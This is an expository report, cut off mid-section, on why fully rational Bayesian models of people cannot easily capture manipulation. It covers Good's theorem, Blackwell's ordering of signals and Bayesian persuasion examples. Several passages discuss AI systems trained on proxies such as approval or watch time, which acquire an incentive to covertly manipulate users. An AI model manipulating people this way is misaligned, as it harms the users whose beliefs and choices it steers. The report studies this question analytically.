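# Why models of fully rational people have trouble representing manipulation

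## The rational person in formal models, and what manipulation means

Models in economics, game theory and much research on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want) usually represent a person as someone who holds probabilities about the world, revises them by Bayes' rule when she learns something, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. This report calls such a person Bayesian-rational. Few modellers think real people are quite like this, but they use the simplification because it is easy to work with and, for many questions, causes little error.

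Assuming that people are fully rational may greatly affect how a model represents manipulation. A Bayesian-rational person cannot expect to lose by receiving free information, and much of what people call manipulation consists of showing or telling a person things, or choosing what to leave out. So a researcher who models such a person, and then looks for an advertiser or AI system that harms her by what it tells her, seems bound to find nothing. How much this matters depends on what the model contains and on what "manipulation" covers.

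### What the model contains

A decision problem has a set of *states*, which are the ways the world might be; a *prior*, which is the probability the person gives each state before she learns anything more; a set of *actions* she can take; and a *utility* for each action in each state, which measures how good the result is for her.

Suppose she is thinking of buying a used car. The car is either sound or faulty, and she puts the chance that it is sound at 60%. A sound car would leave her 2,000 dollars better off, a faulty one 4,000 dollars worse off, and walking away changes nothing. Buying has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 2,000 − 0.4 × 4,000 = −400 dollars, so she would walk away. Then a mechanic inspects the car. He passes 90% of sound cars and, because some faults are hard to spot, 25% of faulty ones. This car passes. If 60 out of 100 cars are sound, 54 sound cars and 10 faulty ones would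 pass, so her probability that this car is sound rises to 54/64, about 84%. The expected payoff of buying is now about 1,060 dollars, so she buys.

Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, a survey of models in which one party decides what another gets to learn, sets out the same steps in symbols. The state $\omega$ comes from a set $\Omega$, the prior is $\mu_0$, and the utility of action $a$ in state $\omega$ is $u(a,\omega)$. A signal $\pi$ fixes, for every state, the probability $\pi(s\mid\omega)$ of each possible observation $s$. When she observes $s$, her posterior (her revised probability) for each state is

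$$\mu(\omega\mid s)=\frac{\pi(s\mid\omega)\,\mu_0(\omega)}{\sum_{\omega'}\pi(s\mid\omega')\,\mu_0(\omega')}$$

and she picks the action $a$ that maximises $\sum_\omega \mu(\omega\mid s)\,u(a,\omega)$.

To apply the formula, she has to know $\pi$, that is, how often the mechanic passes a bad car. Usually somebody chooses $\pi$. Economists call that person the sender and the person who acts on the signal the receiver. The sender's policy is his rule for deciding what to show or say in each circumstance. Suppose the mechanic is the dealer's cousin and passes 80% of faulty cars. A pass then raises her probability that the car is good only to 54/86, about 63%. Buying still has a negative expected payoff, so she doesn't buy. A buyer who didn't know about the cousin would have bought the car.

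### Why modellers use her

The simplest reason is tractability. Kamenica calls the receiver's behaviour "mechanical". Once the modeller has specified the prior, the signal and the utilities, Bayes' rule and one maximisation determine what she does. Only the sender's problem is hard, and it becomes easier because the sender's expected payoff depends only on the receiver's posterior. The modeller can therefore search over the distributions of beliefs that signals can produce, rather than over the signals themselves.

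The model of a rational person also gives definite predictions. Kamenica retells a model of speeding by the economist Edward Lazear, in which $G$ police officers each watch one randomly chosen mile of a road $Z$ miles long. A driver gains $V$ per mile from speeding and pays a fine $K$ if an officer catches her. She should speed everywhere if $V$ is greater than $GK/Z$ and nowhere otherwise. With 5 officers, 100 miles and a fine of 200 dollars, the threshold is 10 dollars a mile, which someone could check. The model also predicts how often a rational person's beliefs are right. Across all the occasions when she is 84% sure of something, she should be right about 84% of the time.

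The utility function that predicts a rational person's choices also measures her welfare, or how well off those choices leave her, so a modeller can use the same equations to judge whether a policy or a product is good for her. If she makes mistakes, her choices no longer reliably show what is good for her, and the modeller has to decide whether to evaluate outcomes using her probabilities or the true ones. The modeller doesn't have to make that decision for a Bayesian-rational person. This is part of the trouble with using her to study manipulation, because the modeller judges her choices by the same standard she used to make them.

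Alignment researchers also use the rational person in their models. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistance game as one in which a human and an AI assistant act in the same world and share the same reward function, but only the human knows what that function is, so the assistant has to learn it. Suppose the assistant initially thinks she is equally likely to want tea or coffee. When she takes down the teapot, it concludes that tea is much more likely and fills the kettle. Her teaching and the assistant's attention to it both emerge from the best joint solution, so nobody has to write rules requiring them. The idea grew out of work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, which extended inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do.

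In the joint optimum of an assistance game, the human's policy is a best response to the assistant's, which means she maximises expected reward given how the assistant behaves. (Emmons and colleagues also study humans who don't manage this.) The assistant has exactly her goals and gains nothing from her loss, so in this ideal case it has no motive for harmful manipulation. The motive appears when designers train a system on a stand-in for her goals. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point to approval, clicks and watch time, any of which a system might raise by manipulating the person who supplies them.

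### Four routes of influence

What a Bayesian-rational person does depends on what she believes, what each action will bring her, what she values, and how she gets from these to a decision. Someone who wants to influence her can try to change any of the four.

He can give her *information*. He shows her the inspection report, mentions that the last owner was a careful driver, or fails to mention the flood. In the symbols above, he is choosing $\pi$, which changes her probabilities but not $u$.

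He can *change her payoffs*, meaning what she gets from buying or from walking away. He might knock 500 dollars off the price, or announce that he will keep her deposit unless she signs today. Offers and threats both change payoffs, and she can respond to either while remaining fully rational.

He can *change her preferences*, and so change the function $u$ itself. After a year of advertisements, she cares about the badge on the bonnet, which used to mean nothing to her.

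The salesman can also *change the buyer's reasoning*. He might keep her in the showroom for four hours until she gives up on the arithmetic, or quote a weekly price because he expects her not to work out the total. Her evidence and tastes stay the same, but she no longer works out from them which action serves her best.

Kamenica instead divides the ways of influencing behaviour into changing preferences, changing technology and providing information, and he calls the last of these persuasion. He counts payments and threats of violence as changes to preferences, but he means "induced" preferences over actions. A bonus changes what a worker would rather do this afternoon without changing what she cares about. Changing technology means making an outcome easier to achieve. For example, teaching drivers to open the car door with the right hand makes them swivel and look for a bicycle. Changes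 to preferences and to technology, in his sense, both come under changed payoffs in the fourfold division. His scheme has no place for deeper changes of taste or for damage to reasoning, which makes sense for an economist who holds tastes and rationality fixed.

Everyday manipulation uses all four. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to do X when she might do Y. He can make it clear that he'll sulk or withdraw his friendship if she does Y. In the model, this emotional blackmail is a threat like any other, so a rational Tonya may well give in after weighing the sulking or the lost friendship. He can make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his, which looks like an attack on her reasoning. He can also dwell on some aspect of Y that she already fears. She learns nothing new from this,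 and it is hard to say whether it changes her reasoning or her preferences, because the border between the two isn't always clear.

### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation has no agreed definition, and the choice of human model settles some of the disputes about it. Carroll and colleagues, who want a notion that could apply to AI systems whose designers never meant them to manipulate anyone, identify four elements that recur in accounts of manipulation.

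A system has an *incentive* to influence a person if doing so raises the reward, or lowers the loss, that it receives in training. A recommender that gets more reward when its users are predictable has an incentive to make them predictable. It may not act on this incentive, because it may have had too little data or training to learn how.

Carroll and colleagues attribute *intent* to a system if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They use this criterion to separate a steady pattern from an accident, not as a theory of machine minds. A system that is trying out actions at random, for example, might do something manipulative once and never again.

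*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. If she knows what the system is doing and meaningfully assents, she is open to persuasion. If she knows but doesn't assent, the system is coercing her.

Finally, on one definition they cite, an action *harms* a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. So harm always needs a baseline for comparison. It is less clear whether manipulation requires harm. When a government makes organ donation the default, registrations rise a great deal because people don't bother to change the form, and one could call that a beneficial manipulation.

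Much of the philosophical literature also describes manipulation as bypassing a person's reason. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) use this idea in defining manipulation by AI systems that act through text. The system manipulates a person when her response benefits the system and happens because the system bypassed her rational deliberation, because she adopted a faulty mental state, or because she was under pressure and faced a penalty for refusing. They concede that this definition is broad and may include a joke or a novel with a twist. They also report the standard worry that nobody has said clearly what bypassing consists of. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs seem to bypass a smoker's deliberation, but many people wouldn't call them manipulation.

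If manipulation must bypass reason, then a Bayesian-rational person can't be manipulated. This result is not very interesting, because the modeller has assumed that she always deliberates correctly. Some manipulation also seems to work through reasoning. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't want you to board a plane and tells you about recent crashes, all of them real. This only works on a person who can draw inferences from evidence.

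If manipulation must leave a person worse off in expectation, then nobody can manipulate a fully rational person using only information. Requiring harm makes this claim more interesting, because it isn't explicitly part of the definition of a Bayesian-rational person that information can't hurt her.

The conclusion depends on each condition. "Only information" excludes the dealer who keeps the deposit. A "fully rational" person must calculate correctly and also, like Kamenica's receivers, "understand how information is generated". The buyer who doesn't know about the cousin fails the second requirement, however well she applies Bayes' rule. "Worse off in expectation" means worse off than if she had decided without the signal, on average over everything it might have shown her, by her own prior probabilities. A buyer can be no worse off in this sense and still regret listening. About one in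 six of the cars that pass the honest mechanic is faulty, and a buyer who gets one loses 4,000 dollars that she would have kept without the inspection. She is unlucky, but the mechanic has not manipulated her. Anyone who thinks that manipulation can leave its target no worse off can reject "requires", and so has no reason to accept the conclusion.

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2023) make a version of the claim in *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, an economics paper about online platforms that steer people towards products that look better than they are. One example is retailers who forecast that a customer is pregnant and send her hidden advertisements for baby products. "This type of behavioral manipulation would not be possible if consumers were fully rational", they write, and if consumers also understood that platforms with vast amounts of data may know things about their preferences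 that they don't know themselves. The second condition matters as much as the first, because the users in the paper's model apply Bayes' rule to all the news they get about a product. They don't realise that the platform knows more than they do, so they learn nothing from what it chooses to offer them.

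## Why information cannot lower a rational person's expected payoff

A woman is deciding whether to buy a dietary supplement that may not work for her. It costs 10 dollars and is worth 20 dollars to her if it works, so buying it leaves her either 10 dollars better off or 10 dollars worse off. If she doesn't buy it, nothing changes. She thinks it has a 0.4 probability of working. Buying it therefore has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 dollars, so she doesn't buy it.

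Then a laboratory offers her a free test. The test comes back positive with probability 0.8 if the supplement works for her and 0.3 if it doesn't, so the overall probability of a positive result is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. By Bayes' rule, her probability that the supplement works rises to 0.32/0.5 = 0.64 after a positive result and falls to 0.08/0.5 = 0.16 after a negative one. She buys after a positive result, for an expected payoff of 2.8 dollars, and doesn't buy after a negative one. Before she sees the result, she therefore expects 0.5 × 2.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.4 dollars, compared with 0 without the test. The value of information is the expected payoff from deciding after a signal minus the expected payoff from deciding without it, which here is 1.4 dollars.

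With other numbers, the value of information might have been zero, but it could not have been negative. This can be proved briefly, but a longer proof shows more clearly what a manipulator would have to change.

### She can always ignore the signal

Once the laboratory offers the test, she has four possible plans.

| Plan | Expected payoff in dollars |
|---|---|
| Never buy | 0 |
| Always buy | −2 |
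| Buy only after a positive result | 1.4 |
| Buy only after a negative result | −3.4 |

Without the test, her only options would be "never buy" and "always buy." Neither depends on the result, so she can still choose either one when there is a test. The test adds two more plans, so the best of her four plans is at least as good as the best of the original two.

She will carry out the best plan because, after each result, she picks the action with the highest expected payoff given that result. A plan's expected payoff is the sum of its contributions from positive and negative results, so choosing the best action after each result gives the largest total.

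In the same symbols as before for the prior, the signal and the utilities, the general version is

$$\sum_s \max_a \sum_\omega \mu_0(\omega)\,\pi(s\mid\omega)\,u(a,\omega)\;\ge\;\max_a \sum_s\sum_\omega \mu_0(\omega)\,\pi(s\mid\omega)\,u(a,\omega)$$

On the left she chooses an action for each signal, while on the right she chooses one action for all signals, as she would with no signal. The two sides are equal when the same action is best, or tied for best, after every signal. Suppose a poorer test came back positive with probability 0.6 if the supplement worked and 0.5 if it didn't. Even a positive result would only raise her probability that it works to 0.44, so she would never buy, and the test would leave her expected payoff unchanged.

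The statistician I. J. Good published this proof, usually called Good's theorem, in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) explains that Good was answering a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. On one view, a probability is a logical relation between a claim and a body of evidence. The probability that a horse will win given only its jockey's name is then just as correct as the probability given everything the bettor knows, so Ayer asked why she should prefer to base her bet on the second. Good answered that she expects to do at least as well with more evidence.

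He wasn't the first to see this. The statistician L. J. Savage had proved a version in 1954, and Torsell finds a closely related argument about repeated bets in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had the idea in the 1920s. Skyrms reproduces a diagram from two pages of Ramsey's unpublished notes in *The Value of Knowledge*.

### A truthful signal can still cost her money

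Imagine 100 people in the woman's position. The supplement works for 40 of them, and 32 of these test positive. It does nothing for the other 60, but 18 of them also test positive. All 50 people with positive results buy it, so 32 gain 10 dollars and 18 lose 10 dollars, an average gain of 1.4 dollars across all 100 people. Without the test, nobody would have bought it. The woman therefore has a 0.18 chance of losing 10 dollars because of a true report, much as the car buyer could lose by listening to an honest mechanic.

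Good's theorem is about her expectation before she sees the result, so it is compatible with these losses. It is also compatible with bad news. Suppose she had started at 0.6 and meant to buy, with an expected payoff of 2 dollars. A negative result would bring her down to 0.3, where buying has an expected payoff of −4 dollars. She would then decide not to buy, and her expected payoff would be 0. This is 2 dollars less than she expected before the test, but by her new beliefs the test has saved her from a bad purchase. A positive result, which had a probability of 0.6, would have raised her expected payoff to 6 dollars. Before the test she would therefore have expected 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 0 = 3.6 dollars, more than the 2 she expected without it.

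### The convexity proof

Let $V(p)$ be the best expected payoff she can get when her probability that the supplement works is $p$. Buying is worth $20p-10$ dollars in expectation and not buying is worth 0, so $V(p)$ is the larger of the two. Its graph is flat until $p=0.5$ and then rises in a straight line.

This graph is convex, which means that a straight line joining any two points on it never passes below it. The same is true in every decision problem of this kind. The expected payoff of a single action is always a straight line (or a flat plane, if there are more than two states), and $V$ follows whichever line is highest at each point. In symbols, for any two beliefs $p$ and $q$ and any weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

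$$V(\lambda p+(1-\lambda)q)\;\le\;\lambda V(p)+(1-\lambda)V(q).$$

On the left, one action has to do for both beliefs. On the right, she can choose a different action for each.

The proof also uses the fact that her posteriors, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, average to her prior. In the example, 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.4. This holds in general because Bayes' rule gives $P(s)\,\mu(\omega\mid s)=\pi(s\mid\omega)\,\mu_0(\omega)$, where $P(s)$ is the overall probability of signal $s$. If she adds this up over all the signals she might receive, the right side equals $\mu_0(\omega)$, since she must receive one signal or another and the $\pi(s\mid\omega)$ terms therefore add to 1. Philosophers call this averaging property reflection, and mathematicians call it the martingale property.

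Together these give the theorem. The average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average (a result known as Jensen's inequality), so

$$\mathbb{E}\,[V(\text{posterior})]\;\ge\;V(\mathbb{E}\,[\text{posterior}])\;=\;V(\text{prior}).$$

The graph's height is 2.8 dollars at one of her posteriors and 0 at the other. The line joining those two points is 1.4 dollars high at $p=0.4$, where the graph's height is 0, so the test is worth 1.4 dollars to her. Ramsey's diagram shows the same thing, with a straight line above a curve.

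$V(0.64)$ is the payoff she will expect after a positive result. It is also the payoff she expects now from that outcome, but only because her present probability that the supplement works, given a positive result, is 0.64. Bayes' rule guarantees that this equals her probability after seeing the result.

The convexity proof covers more cases than the argument about ignoring the signal, because it doesn't require her to state what she has learned. She might become a little more doubtful after hearing the seller's tone of voice, without being able to say why. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for updating on evidence that leaves a person less than certain. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, showed that Good's theorem holds for people who follow this rule. Skyrms goes further and assumes nothing about what happens to the person, only that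 she regards the coming change in her beliefs as learning.

### Comparing one signal with another

Good's theorem compares having a signal with having none. In 1951 the mathematician David Blackwell compared signals with each other.

Suppose that a careless clerk at the laboratory reverses 10% of the results before sending them out. The woman, who knows about the clerk, now gets a positive report with probability 0.74 if the supplement works and 0.34 if it doesn't. Her expected payoff falls from 1.4 dollars to 0.92. The clerk has *garbled* the test, meaning that he has produced a new signal by randomly altering the old one without any further information about the supplement. If $g(s'\mid s)$ is the probability that he reports $s'$ when the true result is $s$, the garbled signal is

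$$\pi'(s'\mid\omega)=\sum_s g(s'\mid s)\,\pi(s\mid\omega).$$

Garbling can't help anybody who decides by expected payoff. If the woman had the original result and wanted the clerk's version, she could make it herself by reversing the result one time in ten. She can therefore do anything with the original that the garbled signal would let her do, so the original must be at least as good. Blackwell also proved the converse. If signal A is not a garbling of signal B, there is some decision problem in which a person would do strictly better with A than with B. So B is at least as good as A for everybody, whatever they want, exactly when A is a garbling of B.

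Good's theorem is a special case of Blackwell's theorem. A signal that is independent of the state is a garbling of every other signal, because anyone can produce it by ignoring the other signal's result and picking one at random, so it ranks last in Blackwell's ordering.

Whether selective disclosure harms someone depends on the baseline. Suppose that the manufacturer holds the test result and passes on only a vague or partial version, and that the woman knows his policy. What she receives is a garbling of the result, so her expected payoff is somewhere between 0, which she gets with no information, and 1.4 dollars, which she gets with the full result. Perfect knowledge of whether the supplement works would raise it to 4 dollars. She can't expect to lose compared with knowing nothing, but she may well lose compared with knowing what he knows, and much of what people dislike about selective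 disclosure is a loss of this second kind.

Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs of signals unranked. Suppose a lenient test passes every supplement that works and half of the useless ones, while a strict test passes half of the supplements that work and none of the useless ones. For the woman in the example, the lenient test is worth 1 dollar and the strict test 2 dollars. A second person has the same prior and also gains 10 dollars if the supplement works, but loses only 2 if it doesn't. She would buy without any test, and the lenient test is worth 60 cents to her while the strict one is worth nothing. A sender who has to pick one test for both people can't give each of them the one that is better for her, and he may choose the one that suits him.

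### When a change of belief counts as learning

Suppose the woman knows that an hour with a salesman will leave her 70% sure that the supplement works, whether or not it does. The averaging property fails here, because her present probability is 0.4 and she expects to end up at 0.7 in every case. She also knows that she will buy once she reaches 0.7. By her present probability, that purchase has an expected payoff of −2 dollars, so she would do better to leave before he starts.

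Someone who expected to learn from the salesman could not be in this position. If she could already see that the evidence would take her to 0.7, she would be at 0.7 now. As Skyrms writes, "If you know where you're going, you're already there". His test for whether a person regards a coming change in her beliefs as learning is that her present probability for a claim, supposing she will end up with probability $x$ for it, should also be $x$. In his example, Ulysses fails this test. He thinks the Sirens will make him stop believing that the rocks are dangerous, and he doesn't think losing this belief would make the rocks any safer. He therefore arranges not to hear the song, and not to be able to act on it if he does.

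Huttegger (2017), in *Reflection*, argues in the opposite direction. He requires that genuine learning never lead a person to expect that she will make worse decisions, and shows that the averaging property follows. So if a person's beliefs are about to change in a way that breaks the property, there is some decision that she expects the change to make worse.

In *Superconditioning* (2024), Huttegger gives another reason to connect averaging with learning. Suppose we know what a person believed before some experience and what she might have believed after it, but not what happened in between. Huttegger proves that her prior is a weighted average of her possible posteriors exactly when we could represent the change as Bayesian updating on some set of propositions, perhaps ones she couldn't express herself. If her prior isn't such an average, no evidence could explain the change. Huttegger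 says that forgetting, manipulation and misinformation can cause such changes.

But the averaging property alone doesn't prove that somebody has learned anything, as Huttegger points out. Suppose the woman reads the laboratory's form upside down. After a positive result she gives the supplement a probability of 0.16, and after a negative one 0.64. Each result has probability 0.5, so her probabilities still average to 0.4. Yet she now buys only after negative results, which is the worst plan in the table, with an expected payoff of −3.4 dollars. Skyrms's condition rules this out because, given that she ends up at 0.64, the supplement has only a 0.16 chance of working. In Huttegger's own, more abstract example, a person has two possible future states of mind, and in each she is 90% sure that she is in the other.

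The averaging property can also fail when a person learns something in one case and nothing in the other. Huttegger discusses a case from the philosophical literature in which you see someone who might be an old friend. You will recognise him if he is your friend, but you won't be able to tell if he is a stranger. Suppose you start with a probability of 0.5 that he is your friend. It will rise to 1 if he is and, if you take your uncertainty at face value, stay at 0.5 if he isn't. The average of these is 0.75, so you can expect to become more confident just by looking. A Bayesian who understood the situation would notice that she hadn't recognised him and conclude that he was a stranger. Some philosophers think that people can't always tell what evidence they have, so they can't always draw this conclusion. Huttegger doubts that such cases are really learning, partly because a person could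 use them to expose herself only to the news she wants.

All of these tests depend on the person's own beliefs, because the average is weighted by the probabilities that she gives to each signal. If the laboratory secretly passes most useless supplements, she will see positive results more often than she expects, but her probabilities will still average to 0.4 under her own weights. She therefore cannot use the averaging property to detect that she has trusted the wrong laboratory.

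The requirement that posteriors average to the prior also leaves an honest sender a great deal of freedom. *Exploitative informing*, a philosophy paper about people who run honest experiments for selfish purposes, calls it "a slim constraint". A sender who can design the experiment can produce any set of posteriors that averages to the prior.

### What the proofs assume

The philosopher Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, says that the theorem is "clearly false" if one states it without restrictions. The proofs above rely on these conditions:

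1. Her preferences stay the same. Both proofs use one utility function before and after the signal. If a sales pitch makes her care about the brand, there are two functions, and the theorem doesn't settle which of them measures how well she has done.
2. She updates by Bayes' rule and knows that she will. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows.
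3. She then takes the best action and knows that she will. Skyrms's "compulsive loser" updates correctly and then picks the worst action available.
4. The information is free, and getting it changes nothing else. Time and attention count as costs. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and makes sure that it is dry by lighting it.
5. She has a correct view of the sender's policy. If the laboratory passes 70% of useless supplements when she thinks it passes 30%, buying after a positive result loses her 1 dollar on average.
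6. Nobody else reacts to her having the information. A seller who finds out about her positive result might raise the price.
7. The expectation uses her own prior. If only one in ten such supplements works, buying after a positive result loses her 1.90 dollars on average, although she has reasoned correctly from the 0.4 she started with.

Good's proof also makes some assumptions that matter more to decision theorists than to the study of manipulation. It uses Savage's theory of choice, in which a person's action tells her nothing about the state of the world. Skyrms shows that the theorem can fail if she treats her own choice as evidence. In one puzzle, a transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box holds a million only if a good predictor has foreseen that she will take the opaque box alone. If she treats her choice as evidence, she takes only the opaque box, since people who do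 that usually get the million. If the predictor offers her a free look inside first, she will refuse. She knows that once she has looked she will take both boxes, whatever she sees, and that taking both would suggest that the opaque box is empty.

The theorem also assumes that she has an exact probability for everything. Someone with imprecise beliefs might be able to say only that the supplement's chance of working is between 0.3 and 0.6. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem doesn't hold for such people if they follow any of the plausible rules for making decisions with imprecise beliefs.

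Of all these conditions, the ones about costs, other people's reactions and the prior can fail even for someone whose reasoning is perfect.

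## How a rational person can still be steered or harmed

Every week a company called BigFarm asks a judge to give it the land of some smaller farm. BigFarm and the judge both know from experience that BigFarm is entitled to the land in 30% of such cases, and neither knows anything more about the case at hand. The judge gets a utility of 1 from a correct verdict and 0 from a wrong one, so she rules for whichever side is more likely to be right. She therefore always rules for the small farm and is right 70% of the time.

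BigFarm's lawyer then proposes an experiment. If BigFarm is entitled to the land, the result will be positive. If it isn't, the result will still be positive with probability 3/7. The judge knows these figures, and the lawyer has to report the result whatever it is. A positive result has probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and BigFarm is entitled to the land in half of the cases that produce one. A positive result raises the judge's probability that BigFarm is entitled to the land to 0.5, just enough for her to find for BigFarm, and a negative result lowers it to 0. BigFarm now wins 60% of its cases, even though it is entitled to the land in only 30% of them and the judge has reasoned perfectly.

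The philosopher David Thorstad presents this case in *Exploitative informing*, adapting it from a criminal trial example in Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In that example, a judge convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent. She also knows that the prosecutor designed his investigation to win as many convictions as possible.

BigFarm can't win more than 60% of the time. The judge's posteriors have to average 0.3, and she finds for BigFarm only at 0.5 or above. If she did so more than 60% of the time, those cases alone would put the average above 0.3. The lawyer reaches the limit with an experiment that leaves her either at exactly 0.5 or certain that BigFarm has no claim. (If she settled ties in favour of the small farm, he could reduce the false positives slightly and win just under 60%.) Hiding bad results or reporting them vaguely wouldn't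 help him, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who commits himself to an honest experiment gains at least as much as he would in any other communication game with a receiver who understands what he is doing.

### Harm compared with what

In 100 cases, the possible experiments have these results.

| Experiment | Cases BigFarm wins | Farms it wins wrongly | Farms it wrongly fails to win | Judge's expected utility |
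|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0.7 |
| BigFarm's | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0.7 |
| A perfectly accurate one | 30 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The judge has lost nothing compared with having no information, as Good's theorem guarantees, but she has lost 0.3 compared with having full information.

Measured against the second baseline, BigFarm would have harmed her just as much by staying silent, because without any experiment she would also have been at 0.7. The same is true of anyone else who could have run an accurate test for her and didn't, though few people would call all of them manipulators.

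People who feel that BigFarm has wronged the judge may have a third baseline in mind, which is what the sender ought to have done. Sometimes the law settles this. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled that a prosecutor violates due process by failing to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. If a prosecutor hides such evidence, it makes sense to measure the loss against full disclosure, because the court had a right to expect it. But BigFarm has no obvious duty to run the most accurate experiment available. A modeller can't work out what the lawyer owes the judge from her utilities and probabilities, so the baseline has to come from somewhere else.

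The small farmers have a much clearer complaint. Before the experiment, none of them lost land that was theirs, and now 30 in every 100 do. Good's theorem does not cover them, because it applies only to the person who receives the signal and makes the decision.

The result looks worse when the receiver bears the consequences of her own decisions. The woman considering the supplement gave it a 0.4 chance of working and would buy it if that chance rose to 0.5. If the manufacturer could design the test, he would do best with one that always came back positive when the supplement worked and came back positive two times in three when it didn't. She would then buy 80% of the time, and her expected gain would be zero.

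### Thorstad's case that this is exploitation

Thorstad rules out the usual explanations for why this kind of influence might be wrong. The sender and receiver start with the same beliefs, the sender tells the truth and withholds nothing, and the receiver knows what he wants and how he plans to get it. Thorstad still finds five features that count against BigFarm.

BigFarm can gather evidence and the judge can't, which gives it *asymmetric constraining power*. It alone decides which of the many possible sets of posteriors she will face. It uses this power for *act manipulation*, choosing the experiment only for its effect on how often she does what BigFarm wants. It also engages in *surplus hogging* by keeping all of the 0.6 gain in total utility that the experiment creates.

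Thorstad adds that a selfish sender can even reduce the total utility of sender and receiver. Suppose BigFarm has insurance that gives it a utility of 0.5 whenever it loses. Its favourite experiment stays the same and yields 0.8 for BigFarm and 0.7 for the judge, a total of 1.5. The accurate experiment would yield 0.65 and 1, a total of 1.65. Adding these utilities assumes that a company's winnings and a judge's satisfaction can be measured on one scale, which the model does not establish.

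The fourth feature is that honest disclosure can strengthen a *relationship of domination*, as with the lawyer who works for BigFarm. Each case needs 50 hours of her time with probability 0.8, and 100 hours otherwise. She receives a fee worth 75 only if she puts in enough hours, and each hour she works lowers her payoff by 1. She would take the case and work 50 hours, for an expected payoff of 0.8 × 75 − 50 = 10. Now BigFarm promises to tell her truthfully, once she has worked 50 hours, whether the case needs more. If it does, she will carry on, since another 50 hours will earn her 75. Her expected payoff rises to 15.

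BigFarm then cuts the fee to 60. Without the promise she would refuse, because 0.8 × 60 − 50 = −2. With it, she has a 0.8 chance of gaining 10 and a 0.2 chance of losing 40, so her expected gain is exactly 0 and she is just willing to accept. BigFarm gets every case finished. Without the promise, it would have had to pay her 250 to make her work the full 100 hours from the start. She is worse off than when the fee was 75 because BigFarm cut her pay, knowing what the information would make her willing to accept. The information caused her loss only indirectly.

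The fifth feature concerns *coarse-grained beliefs*, such as whether the judge thinks BigFarm owns the land. After BigFarm's experiment, she still makes 30 errors in every 100 cases, but all of them now favour BigFarm. I think this is the weakest of the five complaints.

The model assumes that the judge minds both kinds of error equally, so she has no reason to care that one has replaced the other.

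Thorstad argues that all this amounts to exploitation, and that one person can exploit another who consents and benefits, even if no third party suffers. For example, a hiker who would otherwise die of thirst agrees to be a passer-by's servant for life in exchange for water. The passer-by has plainly exploited her, even though the deal leaves her better off. Thorstad also uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's account, on which one person exploits another if, within a systematic relationship, he uses her vulnerability to extract a net benefit. The judge is vulnerable because she needs evidence that only BigFarm can supply.

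This may well be right about exploitation, but manipulation is a different matter. BigFarm has two of the elements of manipulation that Carroll and colleagues list, an incentive and an intent to influence the judge. But it hides nothing from her, and by her own estimate she is no worse off than if it had stayed away. It also does not bypass her reasoning, since the plan works only if she applies Bayes' rule correctly. Thorstad calls it manipulation because BigFarm shapes her actions purely for its own ends, but a shop that cuts its prices to attract customers does that too.

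### Whether she may refuse to listen

Thorstad wants to show that the judge may turn the experiment down, but admits this is hard. Patrick Maher proved in 1990 that, under some further assumptions, a rational person can't expect evidence to make her probabilities less accurate. Here the judge's expected error, measured as the squared distance between her probability and the truth, falls from 0.21 to 0.15, even though her verdicts are no better.

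He suggests that she might care about something besides accuracy. Her beliefs were already well calibrated, since she gave BigFarm a 30% chance of being right and it was right 30% of the time, so the experiment doesn't help her there. She might also object that BigFarm wrongs her as someone who seeks knowledge, by controlling her evidence and the beliefs she forms from it.

On the practical side, Thorstad compares the judge with someone who is offered a share of 10 dollars by another person and knows that if she rejects it, neither gets anything. People often turn down very small shares because they find them unfair. (Thorstad calls this the Dictator Game, but economists usually call the version with a right of refusal the ultimatum game.) The judge might likewise give unfairness or domination a negative utility. Refusing would then be rational without contradicting Good's theorem, which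 assumes that receiving information doesn't itself lower utility. But anyone who dislikes a signal could avoid the theorem in the same way, by giving negative utility to receiving it. Thorstad's other option is to say that she may refuse even though refusing doesn't raise her expected utility.

### What the judge could gain by binding herself

If the judge flatly refuses, she stays at 0.7. She could do better by announcing a stricter standard of proof, if she could bind herself to it.

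Suppose she commits to finding for BigFarm only when her probability reaches 0.75, and BigFarm knows this. Its old experiment would now win nothing. Its best experiment is still certain to be positive when BigFarm is entitled to the land, but has a false-positive rate of 1/7. Positive results then have probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.4, and three-quarters of them are correct. BigFarm wins 40% of its cases, 10% wrongly, and the judge's expected utility is 0.9. For any threshold $t$ of at least 0.5, BigFarm wins a share $0.3/t$ of its cases and her expected utility is

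$$1-\left(\frac{0.3}{t}-0.3\right)=1.3-\frac{0.3}{t}.$$

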